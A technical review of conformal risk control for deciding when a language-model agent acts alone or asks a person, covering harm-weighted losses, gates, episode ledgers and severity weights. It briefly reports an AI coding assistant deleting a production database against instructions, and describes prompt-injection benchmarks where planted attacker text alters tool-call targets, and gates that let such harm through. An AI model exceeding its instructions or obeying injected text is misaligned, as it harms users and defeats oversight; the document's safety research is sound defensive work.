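# Harm-weighted losses in conformal risk control for deciding when an agent should act or ask for help

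## How calibrated agents decide when to ask, and why counting errors is not enough

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and other software, or a robot, carries them out. It might send an email, pay a bill or put a cup on a shelf. Some of its choices are wrong, and a person could have prevented many of these mistakes by answering a brief question, but an agent that asks about everything saves no work. Developers need a rule for when the agent should act alone and when it should ask. The model's confidence is a poor rule, because language models are often confident and wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, turns this unreliable confidence into a rule with a known error rate. The developer runs the model on past cases with known answers and uses the results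 to set a confidence cut-off.

The usual rule limits how often the agent is wrong. This is a poor fit for an agent that handles both cups and bank transfers, because a mistake with a transfer can do far more harm than a mistake with a cup. Newer methods let the user limit the expected harm instead.

### From confidence scores to a prediction set

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, the best-known version for robots. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model first writes four candidate next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds a fifth, E, for "an option not listed here". The system then gives the list back to the model as a multiple-choice question and reads off the probability of each letter. Using single letters removes a bias against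 longer options, since a long sentence tends to have a lower probability than a short one whatever its merits.

Split conformal prediction uses those probabilities as confidence scores without assuming they are accurate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes the general method, which divides the data in two. One part trains the model, and the other, the calibration set, only sets the cut-off. For example, the calibration set might contain nine tasks for which a person has marked the right option, and the user might accept an error rate ε of 20%.

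1. For each task, subtract the model's confidence in the right option from 1. The result is high when the model thought little of the right answer. Say the nine scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.16, 0.21, 0.30, 0.38, 0.55 and 0.80.
2. Compute (n + 1)(1 − ε), where n is the number of calibration tasks, and round up to a whole number. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8.
3. Take the eighth smallest score, 0.55.
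4. In a new task, keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. The options that remain form the prediction set.

KnowNo acts if the set holds exactly one option and asks otherwise. If its confidence is 0.81 in the plastic bowl and 0.12 in the metal one, only the plastic bowl meets the threshold for the set, and the robot goes ahead. If the confidences are 0.48 and 0.46, both bowls meet it, and the robot asks which one the person meant. If the person sees that the right option is missing from the list, they stop the robot.

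The set is guaranteed to contain the right option with probability at least 1 − ε, here 80%. This guarantee assumes only that the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same however they are reordered. If the new task's score is ranked with the nine old ones, it is then equally likely to take any of the ten places. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the set includes the right option. The n + 1 comes from counting the new score along with the n old ones. It also explains why a small calibration set cannot support a strict target. With nine tasks and a 5% error rate, the cut-off would have to be the tenth smallest of nine scores, which does not exist, so the set would have to include every option. A 5% error rate requires at least 19 tasks.

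The coverage holds even with a worse model, but the system asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues swapped in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model biased towards the letters D and E, the system still met its 85% target. It asked for help in 86% of tasks, versus 67% with Google's PaLM 2-L.

The exchangeability assumption can fail. It holds for independent draws from one fixed distribution and for draws without replacement from a fixed pool, but not for successive steps of one task, because what the robot does first changes what it sees next. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating on whole sequences of steps, scoring each sequence by the step where the model had least confidence in the right option. New kinds of task can also break the assumption, and no calculation on the old data will reveal it.

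The 80% is also an average over all the calibration sets one might have collected, so the success rate with any particular set can be higher or lower. Someone who calibrates once and then runs the robot for months would want a guarantee for that particular set. To provide one, KnowNo uses 400 calibration tasks and a slightly stricter internal error level, so that the target holds for 99% of possible calibration sets. The remaining 1% is the failure probability, δ. Labelling 400 single-step tasks took about an hour and a half.

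Coverage becomes task success only if the person answers faithfully and the robot can carry out the action it has chosen. The second condition does not always hold. In the kitchen trials, the robot settled on a right plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system that does not assume the robot can carry out its choice. It predicts the outcomes of several possible movements, adds "none of the above" to the list, and asks a person to correct the movement when that is the only option left. Other work tries to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025), for example, describes a way to fine-tune the planner so that its prediction sets shrink. KnowNo's rule remains a reference point in the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), and these later methods keep its definition of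 failure.

### What an error count leaves out

That failure is called miscoverage: the right answer is missing from the prediction set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show that limiting miscoverage is the same as limiting the average of a loss that is 1 when the right answer is missing and 0 when it is there. The loss is 1 whether the agent puts a cup on the wrong shelf or sends a payment to the wrong account.

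Suppose payments make up 5% of an agent's tasks and the user accepts an error rate of 15%. The agent could get every payment wrong and everything else right, and its error rate would be only 5%, well within the limit. Asking for help doesn't solve this, because the set rule responds to ambiguity and ignores the stakes. If the model is confident about the wrong account, the set holds only that account and the agent sends the money without asking.

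*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) gives a measured example of why counting errors is not enough. It tested several GPT-4 planners on household tasks with built-in dangers and counted how often each planner was certain of an unsafe action. Two planners had the same success rate, with sets that included the user's intention in exactly 87.5% of tasks. The one that reasoned step by step before writing out its set was certain of an unsafe action in 4.0% of tasks, compared with 1.5% for the one that looked up worked examples and then applied conformal calibration. On 200 test tasks that is eight cases against three, too few to say which planner is safer in the long run. But the success rate would not show such a difference on any number of tasks, because it counts only whether the set includes the user's intention.

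KnowNo itself did well on that measure, with unsafe actions in 1.0% of tasks, but probably in large part because it asked for help so often. It asked in 77.5% of all tasks, and in 51.3% of those where the instruction was perfectly clear. In 7% of tasks, its set included an unsafe option. If the set also includes the right option, it still satisfies the coverage guarantee, even though the robot may now be offering a person the metal bowl.

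*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes the simplest version of the argument. A read-only search and an irreversible transfer can each have a 20% chance of being wrong, but only the search can easily be retried. *CASEL* therefore multiplies the probability of failure by the severity of the consequence. On a scale where the worst outcome is 1, a search whose failure scores 0.05 has an expected loss of 0.01, while a transfer whose failure scores 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.18.

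Zhang and colleagues then simulated agents that take 20 actions in a row. They compared a gate that ranks actions by chance of failure with one that also weighs consequences and reversibility, giving both the same safeguards and the same amount of computation. The two gates had similar shares of runs with no failed action (48.8% for the first and 47.0% for the second), but the share with at least one seriously harmful failure was 14.75% for the first and 7.02% for the second. Part of that gain required more human time, since the second gate sent 8.7% of actions to a person for approval and the first sent 6.9%. A bigger limitation is that Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each safeguard works (human approval, for instance, removes 96% of failures). The halving therefore depends on agents and safeguards behaving as simulated, and was not measured on a deployed agent.

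Evidence from real models is less clear-cut but supports the same conclusion. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a success rate cannot distinguish a harmless formatting slip from a deleted file. One of their examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. In tests of 15 models, they score how often the models violate rules separately from how severe the violations are. Most violations were of low or moderate severity but a few were severe, a difference that a plain count would hide.

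Whether weighting errors by harm makes an agent more cautious depends on where its errors fall. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, counts every error equally in its main results, then repeats the analysis with three tiers of harm, weighted 1, 3 and 9. With a ceiling of 20% on the weighted error rate, the share of the work that the model could take on roughly halved on one dataset and rose slightly on another. Both figures assume a perfect choice of cut-off, so they are upper limits and carry no guarantee.

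### A gate on one proposed action

A prediction set needs a list of options, at least one of which counts as right. An agent that operates a phone or calls software tools seldom has such a list, and several recent systems use a simpler method. The agent proposes one action, and a separate scorer gives that action a risk score between 0 and 1. The agent carries out the action if the score is at or below a threshold, τ, and otherwise asks for help. This rule is called the gate. Raising τ lets the agent act more often without asking.

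*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) puts such a gate on an agent that operates phone apps. When the score is too high, a second model looks at the rejected action and recommends confirming it with the user, thinking again or giving up. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same comparison to tool calls, and hands control to a person or to a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system where mistakes do no damage). The scale runs the other way in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), where a higher threshold means more asking. Its balanced setting was 0.38 for a low-risk ticketing service and 0.78 for a high-risk identity service. Setting a separate threshold for each service takes account of that service's stakes, but doesn't distinguish small mistakes from large ones within it.

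With the gate, the person sees a single proposal instead of a shortlist, but the developer needs to know only the outcome of carrying out the proposed action in each past case, rather than the right option, as KnowNo requires. CORA labels that outcome harmful or harmless. This improves on miscoverage because a clumsy tap that harms nobody no longer counts against the agent, but a leaked photo still counts the same as an emptied bank account.

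The label can be graded rather than yes or no. Both CORA and G-CARB set τ with conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that limits the average of a bounded loss, and that loss can be a measure of how severe the harm is. The limit applies only to the loss the user supplies, which is why Yu and colleagues stress the choice of loss.

The user first defines the loss by deciding which outcomes count as harm and how bad each is relative to the worst. They then choose the unit on which to compute it, which could be one argument of a tool call, one action or a complete run of the agent. This choice matters because, as Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, averaging can hide a failure in one rare high-risk field, such as the recipient of an email, among the harmless fields around it.

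To calibrate the agent, the user next sets a risk budget, α, which is the highest expected loss they will accept. They then choose the threshold τ using labelled past cases, with either conformal risk control or Learn then Test, which treats each candidate threshold as a statistical hypothesis. The resulting guarantee needs careful reading, because a limit on average harm still allows rare disasters, on which there is little data. In the skin-lesion study in *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), zero errors in 42 cases of one cancer were not enough to certify an error rate below 5% after correction for multiple testing.

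Asking for help must also carry a penalty, because a gate that always asks stays within any limit on harm but is useless. Once the agent is in use, the user has to keep checking that its cases still resemble those in the calibration set.

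## Defining the harm loss and its severity weights

CORA's loss for a proposed action multiplies two yes-or-no values: whether the action would do harm, and whether the agent carries it out. Feng and colleagues write it as ℓ · 1{s ≤ τ}. Here ℓ is the harm label, s is the risk score, and 1{s ≤ τ} equals 1 when the score is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The harm loss keeps this form but replaces the label with a severity weight w between 0 and 1:

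L(τ) = w · 1{s ≤ τ}

Severity weights range from 0 for a harmless action to 1 for the worst outcome the user counts. If the agent asks for help, the loss is 0 whatever the weight.

In an invented example, an office assistant sends messages, edits files and pays bills. Its developer has a record of 999 past proposed actions and knows what each would have led to. Minor harm, such as a meeting booked at the wrong hour, gets a weight of 0.01. Moderate harm, such as an internal document sent to the wrong colleague, gets 0.1. Severe and irreversible harm, such as a payment to a stranger's account, gets 1. The table shows the harm the assistant would have caused at five thresholds.

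| Threshold τ | Help requests | Minor harms | Moderate harms | Severe harms | Summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 450 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 250 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 1.52 |
| 0.6 | 140 | 25 | 8 | 2 | 3.05 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 14 | 4 | 5.8 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 6 | 8.6 |

At τ = 0.4 the sum is 12 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 1 = 1.52. Raising τ from 0.2 to 0.4 avoids 200 help requests. The number of harms roughly triples, from 5 to 17, but the summed loss grows elevenfold, mostly because of one bad payment.

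### What conformal risk control requires of the loss

The loss must be bounded because conformal risk control assumes the largest possible loss for the one unseen case. This is why the weights stop at 1. With this limit, if the assistant could also wipe the company's backups, that would count the same as one lost payment, unless the developer gave wiping the backups a weight of 1 and scaled all the other weights down.

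The loss must also never fall when the agent gets more autonomy. If each case keeps the same weight at every threshold, the gate meets this condition, because raising τ only adds to the actions the agent carries out and no action has a negative weight. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which calibrates whole runs of tool-using agents, calls the condition natural when the threshold decides between accepting, retrying and escalating. In a long task, however, carrying out one more action can change everything that follows, and a loss computed per episode has to take that into account.

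Finally, the most cautious setting must keep the loss within the risk budget. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies conformal risk control to software controllers built from written requirements, imposes this limit in every possible case, not just on average. A gate with its threshold below every risk score asks about everything, so its loss is zero. This is partly a matter of definition, because the loss doesn't count harm that happens after the assistant asks, such as when the person approves a harmful payment or a bill goes unpaid while the assistant waits for an answer.

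### Prediction sets and a loss that rises and falls

A planner that uses prediction sets can break the rule about autonomy. KnowNo acts when its set holds exactly one option and asks otherwise. Suppose the person meant the plastic bowl, but the robot has a confidence of 0.70 in the metal bowl and 0.25 in the plastic one. With a confidence cut-off of 0.8, the set is empty, so the robot asks and the loss is zero. With a cut-off of 0.5, the set holds only the metal bowl, so the robot puts it in the microwave and the loss is positive. With a cut-off of 0.2, the set holds both bowls, so the robot asks and the loss returns to zero.

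Neither raising nor lowering the cut-off is therefore always more cautious, and a search that stops at the first acceptable value may stop in the wrong place. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) covers bounded losses that rise and fall like this one, and its theorems limit how far the risk can exceed the target. Learn then Test avoids the problem because it can test each cut-off separately.

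A simpler repair is to let the robot act on its highest-confidence option when the set is empty. It then acts whenever the set holds at most one option, meaning its second-highest confidence is below the cut-off. This turns the rule into a gate, with the second-highest confidence as the risk score. In the example the score is 0.25, so the robot takes the metal bowl if the cut-off is above that and asks if it is below. But the robot may also act when it has little confidence in any option. A purpose-built risk score would probably do better.

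### The harm of acting and the cost of omission

Another option is to keep the prediction sets and weight miscoverage by severity. Enlarging a set never increases this loss, so it meets the monotonicity requirement of conformal risk control. But sometimes the cases where the set omits the right answer hardly overlap with those where the agent acts harmfully.

*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) splits the miscoverage of a system that sorts network security alerts into wrong automated decisions and misses on alerts the system declined to decide. In one test with the language model Qwen-3 8B and a miscoverage target of 20%, the right label was missing from about 22% of the prediction sets. All of these misses fell on alerts the system had declined to decide, so it made no wrong automated decisions. Tightening the miscoverage limit in that case would make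 the system more cautious without preventing any harm.

Weighting miscoverage also requires choosing between the severity of the action the user wanted and that of the action the assistant took. If the user wants the office assistant to search a folder and it pays a bill twice instead, the missed search does almost no harm, but the double payment does. If the user wants it to stop a fraudulent payment and it tidies the inbox instead, the tidying is harmless, but failing to stop the payment may cost thousands. The harm loss covers only harm from the action taken, so it includes the double payment but not the missed fraud.

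Omissions may well deserve their own limit. But adding them to the harm loss is risky because asking could then produce a higher loss than acting. If the fraudulent payment leaves while the assistant waits for a reply, a higher threshold would lower the loss, which conformal risk control does not permit. Losses that include a penalty for asking for help have the same problem.

### Where the weights come from

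The clearest graded severity weights come from medicine and road safety, where researchers have used them to score omissions. An agent developer can reuse these scales but has to apply them to actions.

Money is the most familiar scale for severity. *CHOIR* (Rafe and Das, 2026) predicts sets of possible injury levels for drivers in Texas crash records, using the US police's five-step scale from no injury to death. If the set omits the recorded level, the loss is the cost of that injury divided by the cost of a death. The costs come from the US Department of Transportation, and anyone can check the ratios.

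Dividing by the worst outcome makes the average loss very small when that outcome is rare. Across the test records, the average weight was only about 0.005. Rafe and Das first tried budgets from 0.01 to 0.10, but even the smallest possible sets met them all, so the limit had no effect. It also had no effect with a loss that counted only deaths, which made up 0.31% of the records. The bound held, but the sets missed 62.4% of the 2,475 fatal cases. A budget of 0.0005 reduced this to 16.2%.

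A user should therefore calculate the average loss when the assistant never asks for help before choosing a budget. For the office assistant, this is 8.6 / 999, or about 0.86%. A budget of 1% is higher than that and would let the assistant act on every proposal, causing all six severe harms.

Where no prices exist, a classification can supply distances. Gu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation*, introduce Conformal Severity Control, which recommends a set of drugs for each hospital patient. If the set lacks a drug that the doctors prescribed, the severity depends on how close the nearest recommended drug is in the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification, a tree that sorts drugs from broad groups down to fine ones:

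s(y, k) = 1 − depth(LCA(y, k)) / D

Here y is the prescribed drug, k is a recommended one, and LCA, their lowest common ancestor, is the narrowest class that contains both. D is the depth of the tree, four levels in the experiments. Severity is 0.25 for two drugs that share three levels and 1 for two that share no levels. An empty set also scores 1. The patient's loss is the average over all prescribed drugs, so it stays between 0 and 1, never rises as the set grows, and reaches zero when the set contains every drug.

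On MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital, limits of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.35 produced average severities of 0.122, 0.244 and 0.347. Loosening the limit shrank the average set from 28.5 drugs to 11.7. Under the 0.25 limit, however, the worst-matched quarter of a patient's drugs had a severity of about 0.62. When Gu and colleagues calibrated on that quarter directly, keeping its severity below 0.25 required sets of about 41 drugs instead of 16.

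It is an open question whether distance in the tree tracks clinical harm, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. Distance is an even more doubtful measure of harm for an office assistant. One could measure how far the wrong recipient of an email is from the right one in the organisation chart, but a misdirected salary list may do more damage within the team than in a distant branch.

Most agent developers have neither a price list nor a suitable tree, so they have to rely on judgement. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a rubric for judging tool calls, which defines harm as severe if it involves a loss above $1,000, irreversible damage or a threat to someone's safety. The judge then picks one of five labels, from "certain no risk" (3 points) to "likely severe risk" (0 points).

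These points would make poor severity weights because "likely mild risk" and "possible severe risk" both score 1 point. In the harm loss, the calibration cases already reflect how often each harm occurs, so the weight should describe only how bad the harm is. Otherwise, likelihood counts twice. Under the rubric, the judge must also treat most failed tool calls as riskless, which would understate the danger if a call failed only because of a temporary network outage.

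The office assistant's weights are also judgements of this kind, and the theory gives no reason to prefer steps of ten. A ratio of 1 to 100 means that the developer would accept a hundred misplaced meetings to avoid one lost payment. The guarantee holds whether or not the ratio is sensible, so it can't be used to detect a bad one. If the developer instead used the weights of 1, 3 and 9 from the medical-image study *Adapt or Calibrate?*, divided by 9 to fit the scale, the summed loss at τ = 0.4 would rise from 1.52 to 3.67, and the severe harm's share of it would fall from 66% to 27%. Nuisances would then largely determine the threshold.

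A developer who cannot settle on one set of ratios can calibrate with each of several sets and use the lowest resulting threshold. Lowering τ never raises the harm loss, so the limit holds for every set, but the agent asks for help more often.

### Who labels the harm

To label harm, someone has to judge what would have happened if the agent had acted, even when an earlier gate stopped it. For CORA, Feng and colleagues built Phone-Harm, a benchmark of 150 harmful and 150 harmless phone tasks. People wrote the tasks and labelled the harmful ones step by step. Rahman and colleagues instead use planted attacks and label an argument as violated if untrusted text changed it against the user's wishes. These labels take little effort to produce because the tester knows what the attacker wanted. Neither kind of label has grades of severity.

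Any guarantee based on these labels applies to recorded harm, which can differ a good deal from real harm. Rafe and Das cite Wisconsin research that matched police crash reports with medical records. The reports and records agreed on injury severity only about half the time, and the police more often understated it. Rafe and Das bounded the true injuries by assuming that they are close to the recorded ones in 98% of cases. The other 2% could be anything, so they add 0.02 to the bound. The average weight was only 0.005, so this addition alone made the bound useless at every budget.

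The same arithmetic applies to agents. If 1% of the labels understate the harm, the true expected loss can be up to 0.01 higher than the recorded loss. For the office assistant, about ten severe harms could be hidden this way, and they would outweigh all the recorded harm at full autonomy.

Labelling mistakes change the loss far more when the harm is severe. If a labeller marks the severe case at τ = 0.4 as minor, the summed loss drops from 1.52 to 0.53. If the labeller overlooks a minor harm, it drops by 0.01. With a limited labelling budget, getting a second opinion on every case that might be severe is probably more useful than relabelling every case.

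### Weighting the loss or weighting the score

Changing the weights in the loss moves the threshold but not the risk scores, so the agent still lets actions through in the same order. In the medication study, for example, Gu and colleagues took a method that counts all missed drugs equally and tuned it to match the recall or set size of Conformal Severity Control. The tuned method produced the same cut-off and identical sets. Recommending the 16 highest-scoring drugs to every patient even gave a slightly lower average severity, 0.221 against 0.244. The weighted loss adds a way to state the limit in terms of severity.

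The order matters a great deal for a gate. The search and the transfer in the *CASEL* example are equally likely to go wrong. If the risk score is just that likelihood, no threshold can allow the search and stop the transfer, and a weighted loss can only lower τ until the agent asks about both. Multiplying the likelihood by severity, as *CASEL* does, gives the transfer a higher score. The guarantee holds with either score, but the agent asks for help less often when the score includes severity.

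Several systems use severity to compute a risk score or build a prediction set, without changing what is guaranteed. *NEXUS* (2026) feeds markers for irreversible, sensitive and deleting steps into a model that scores the risk of a whole plan. It chooses its thresholds by performance on validation data, which does not by itself limit expected harm. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) uses the losses from decisions to choose which options go into a set. In its tests, which included medical diagnosis, this reduced critical mistakes, especially where errors outside the set caused large losses. The guarantee is still about how often the set contains the right answer.

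*Conformal Non-Coverage Risk Control (CNCRC)*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, weights the conformal scores by risk and replaces the limit on how often sets miss the right label with an upper bound on the risk of missing it. It outperformed all the baselines on a large clinical benchmark. The bound still only covers the risk of leaving the right label out of the set, so a developer applying it to an agent would have to redefine the risk around the action taken.

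A risk-weighted loss performed poorly in the most direct test on tool-using agents. Rahman and colleagues calibrated it and three other losses, each with a single threshold for all the arguments of a tool call. They aimed to keep violations below 1% in target arguments, such as the recipient of an email. Across six language models, each loss either exceeded that limit, with violations as high as 21.2%, or blocked so much that utility fell to 0.4% on one model. A heavier weight makes a rare violation count for more, but averaging can still hide it. Separate thresholds for each type of argument kept violations at or below 0.3%, with utility between 9.4% and 14.9%. The risk score in this test was computed with access to the attacker's text, so a deployed system would probably do worse.

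## Choosing whether to control arguments, actions or episodes

A risk budget limits an average, so its meaning depends on what the developer averages over. This unit of control can be an argument, an action or an episode (a complete run of the agent on a task). Suppose each of the office assistant's episodes has 20 actions, and each action has five arguments, such as the recipient and body of an email. For simplicity, every harm counts as 1. The table shows what a budget of 1% allows for each unit.

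| Unit of control | Harms allowed per 100 episodes | Episodes with harm, if harms are independent | Episodes with harm, if harms never share an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 100 | 63% | 100% |
| Action | 20 | 18% | 20% |
| Episode | 1 | 1% | 1% |

The true share of episodes with harm also depends on how the harms cluster. If one misread instruction causes errors throughout an episode, the harms are concentrated in a few episodes and the share is lower.

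When the action is the unit, the loss can be averaged over all proposed actions or only over those carried out. Feng and colleagues' formula averages over all proposed actions and counts the ones the gate stops as zero, although they describe a budget of 0.01 as ensuring that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. At τ = 0.4, the office assistant's summed loss of 1.52 averages 0.15% over the 999 proposals but 0.20% over the 749 actions it carries out. If a gate stopped nine proposals in ten, a 1% budget would allow harm in 10% of the actions carried out. Zhang and colleagues limit the average over actions carried out. That average can fall when the threshold rises, if the extra actions are mostly harmless, so it violates the monotonicity condition of conformal risk control and needs a different bound.

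A developer who wants a limit per episode can divide it by the number of actions and use the result as the limit for each action. This works however strongly the actions depend on each other, because the expected total harm is the sum of the actions' expected harms. *Muninn* (2026), a method for speeding up diffusion models that generate trajectories, similarly splits its accepted failure rate evenly over steps.

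The drawback is that this requires more data. For the office assistant, a budget of 1% per episode becomes 0.05% per action. The strictest budget that n calibration cases can support is 1/(n + 1), so a 0.05% budget requires at least 1,999 cases. Actions from the same episode depend on each other, which is why Zhang and colleagues use only one record per episode for calibration. A developer who does the same would need at least 1,999 logged episodes, compared with at least 99 when calibrating on whole episodes.

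### The harm ledger and the stopped prefix

Some harms can't be traced to one action. Yu and colleagues describe an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note and later emails the note outside the organisation. Labels on individual actions can miss the leak because it results from the actions combined. Their method, CARB (Conformal Agent Risk Budget), computes one loss per episode from logs of episodes that ran without a gate.

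1. Pick a threshold and go through the logged episode from the start, scoring each proposed action using only what was known at that point.
2. Stop at the first proposal that scores above the threshold. The actions before it form the stopped prefix, which is the part of the episode that the gate would have let through.
3. Check the stopped prefix against the harm ledger, a record of events that the developer defined as harmful in advance. The loss is 1 if any such event occurred and 0 otherwise.
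4. Do this for every episode and every candidate threshold, then choose the highest threshold whose average loss, after a small correction, is within the budget.

An event stays in the ledger even if the agent later repairs the damage. Raising the threshold never shortens the stopped prefix, so it never lowers the loss, as conformal risk control requires. The actions within an episode may depend on each other in any way, since only whole episodes have to be exchangeable.

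This also deals with the problem that one more action can change everything after it, because the log fixes what comes next and the gate hands over permanently at its first rejection. As a result, the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant that asks a question and then continues the task.

The whole episode is also a better unit than the final answer. *ToolChain-CRC* splits the risk of accepting a run into failures visible in the final answer and earlier failures that left the answer looking fine. A gate calibrated on the final answer limits only the risk of visible failures. If the office assistant copies a private file to a public folder while preparing a correct report, a check of the report will miss the leak.

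Yu and colleagues tested only a yes-or-no ledger, but their theorem covers any episode loss between 0 and 1 that is zero for an empty prefix and never falls as the prefix grows. A developer can therefore use severity weights, but must decide how to combine them. Suppose the assistant sends three internal documents to the wrong colleagues in one episode, each with a weight of 0.1. Taking the largest weight gives a loss of 0.1, so the second and third mistakes add nothing to the loss. Adding the weights and capping the sum at 1 gives 0.3. *ToolChain-CRC* combines step risks with the formula 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…, which would give 0.271 here and always falls between the other two. The capped sum is probably the easiest to explain, but under any of these rules, an episode that includes a lost payment already has a loss of 1, so further mistakes can't raise it.

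### How harmless steps hide a harmful one

An alternative is to divide the harm in each episode by the number of actions the agent carried out. Yu and colleagues prove that this rate can stay within the budget α however many episodes end in harm. In their construction, every episode has K actions, where K is at least 1/α. The last action is harmful in a fraction p of the episodes, and all other actions are harmless. Even if the agent never asks for help, the rate is 1/K in harmful episodes and zero in the rest, so it never exceeds α, although p can be far above α.

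With a budget of 5% and episodes of 20 actions, for example, 30% of the episodes could end in a bad payment. One bad payment in 20 actions is a rate of 5% for those episodes, and the average over all episodes would be 1.5%.

The same thing happened in logged runs. Yu and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do ordinary office tasks while some tool results contain planted instructions from an attacker. They logged 984 episodes without a gate for each of two language models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. They replayed the gates on each log, randomly splitting it into calibration and test halves 200 times. The ledger covered privacy leaks, financial actions, irreversible actions, social actions and security events. The table gives the average results of limiting the harmful-step rate.

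| Model | Budget | Harmful-step rate | Episodes with harm | Episodes with harm, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The step rate met its budget every time, but in three of the four settings the share of episodes with harm was the same as with no gate. Calibrating on the ledger kept the average share below budget in all four settings.

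The step-rate gate scored only the current proposal, while the ledger-based gates also used earlier records, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the unit of control alone. Yu and colleagues built the step-rate gate themselves as an analogue of action-level control, so the result is not a test of CORA. Nobody has independently checked the ledger's labels against human judgement.

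Under the episode-level limit with a 5% budget, the ledger-based gates with shortened context stopped about half of the Qwen2.5 episodes and 99% of the Qwen3 episodes. With one of these gates, Qwen2.5 finished 16.8% of its tasks without a handover, down from 43.6% with no gate.

Harm per episode can be controlled without capping the total predicted risk as the episode runs. Zhang and colleagues tested such a cap in simulation, adding up the predicted risk of executed actions and blocking direct execution once the total would exceed a limit. With the same amount of computation, the share of runs with a seriously harmful failure rose from 7.02% to 11.82%. Once the limit was reached, the system used its checks on low-risk actions late in the run. The cap also reduced the share of actions sent to a person from 8.7% to 4.3%, so some of the extra harm was a trade-off for less human work. CARB's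 ledger instead records harm that occurred in past episodes and is used only to set the threshold.

### Which earlier records the scorer needs

A scorer that receives only the current proposal can't distinguish a leak from an ordinary email if the two look the same. Suppose a quarter of such emails are leaks and the limit on expected loss is 5%. If the gate lets through a fraction q of the emails, the expected loss is 0.25q, so q can be at most 0.2. The gate would then have to stop at least 80% of the harmless emails too, and calibration can't fix this because it doesn't give the scorer any more information.

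G-CARB, the second version of the method, gives the scorer selected earlier records. It links two records if, for example, they share an object identifier or the later one repeats distinctive text from the earlier one. When the agent proposes sending something out, G-CARB searches for a chain of links from private data to the proposal and gives the scorer only the records in that chain. If there is no chain, the scorer gets the proposal and the earlier records that lead to it. The ledger still covers every executed action.

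On AgentDojo, this removed 51% to 60% of the records at the 5% and 10% budgets. Compared with a scorer that received the full history, it raised the share of Qwen2.5 tasks finished without a handover by 10.2 percentage points at the 5% budget and 2.9 points at the 10% budget. For Qwen3, the share rose by 8.1 points at the 10% budget but did not improve at 5%, where the gate stopped almost everything.

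But a random selection of the same number of records did about as well. At the 5% budget, the average harm was the same to three decimal places, and the share of episodes stopped differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. This is probably because the scorer adds a fixed amount to the risk score for each kind of warning sign. Private data anywhere in the records raises the score, even if it has nothing to do with the proposal, so removing records at random also prevents false alarms.

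The graph did help in episodes that Yu and colleagues constructed to need it. In one set of 80 leaks and 240 similar but harmless episodes, all the gates stopped every leak. G-CARB stopped none of the harmless episodes, the full-history version stopped a third of them and the random version two thirds. In another set, which interleaved unrelated tasks, G-CARB again avoided needless stops, but so did a scorer that received only the current proposal. The graph also depends on visible traces such as identifiers and exact copied text. When Yu and colleagues removed both without changing the threshold, every leak got through. So far, the evidence is stronger for calibrating on episodes than for choosing records with a graph.

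### How common arguments hide a rare one

Dilution also happens within a single tool call. Rahman and colleagues give each argument a role. A target specifies where something goes, such as an email recipient or a payment account, and a credential determines whose authority the agent uses. Content, such as the body of an email, may legitimately reflect outside text. The loss is 1 if the gate lets through a violated argument, meaning one that untrusted text has changed.

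Let p be the share of all arguments that have a given role, and V the violation rate within that role. Those violations alone contribute pV to the overall rate. The other roles can't contribute less than zero, so if the overall rate is at most α, then pV ≤ α, and therefore

V ≤ α/p

The tightest possible bound on one role's violation rate is the budget divided by that role's share of arguments, because all the violations might fall in that role. In the AgentDojo runs, targets made up about 12% of arguments. A 1% budget allows ten violations in 1,000 arguments, and if all ten fall among the 120 targets, the violation rate for targets is 8.3%. The share of targets ranged from 6% to 21% across the six language models, so the same budget could allow a rate of about 5% to 17% for targets, depending on the model.

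Rahman and colleagues also measured this effect. With a pooled budget of 10%, GPT-4o had a target violation rate of 10.5%. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, GPT-4o-mini had an overall violation rate of 2.9% under the same budget, but the gate let through every attacked target.

### Why a heavier weight did not protect the rare role

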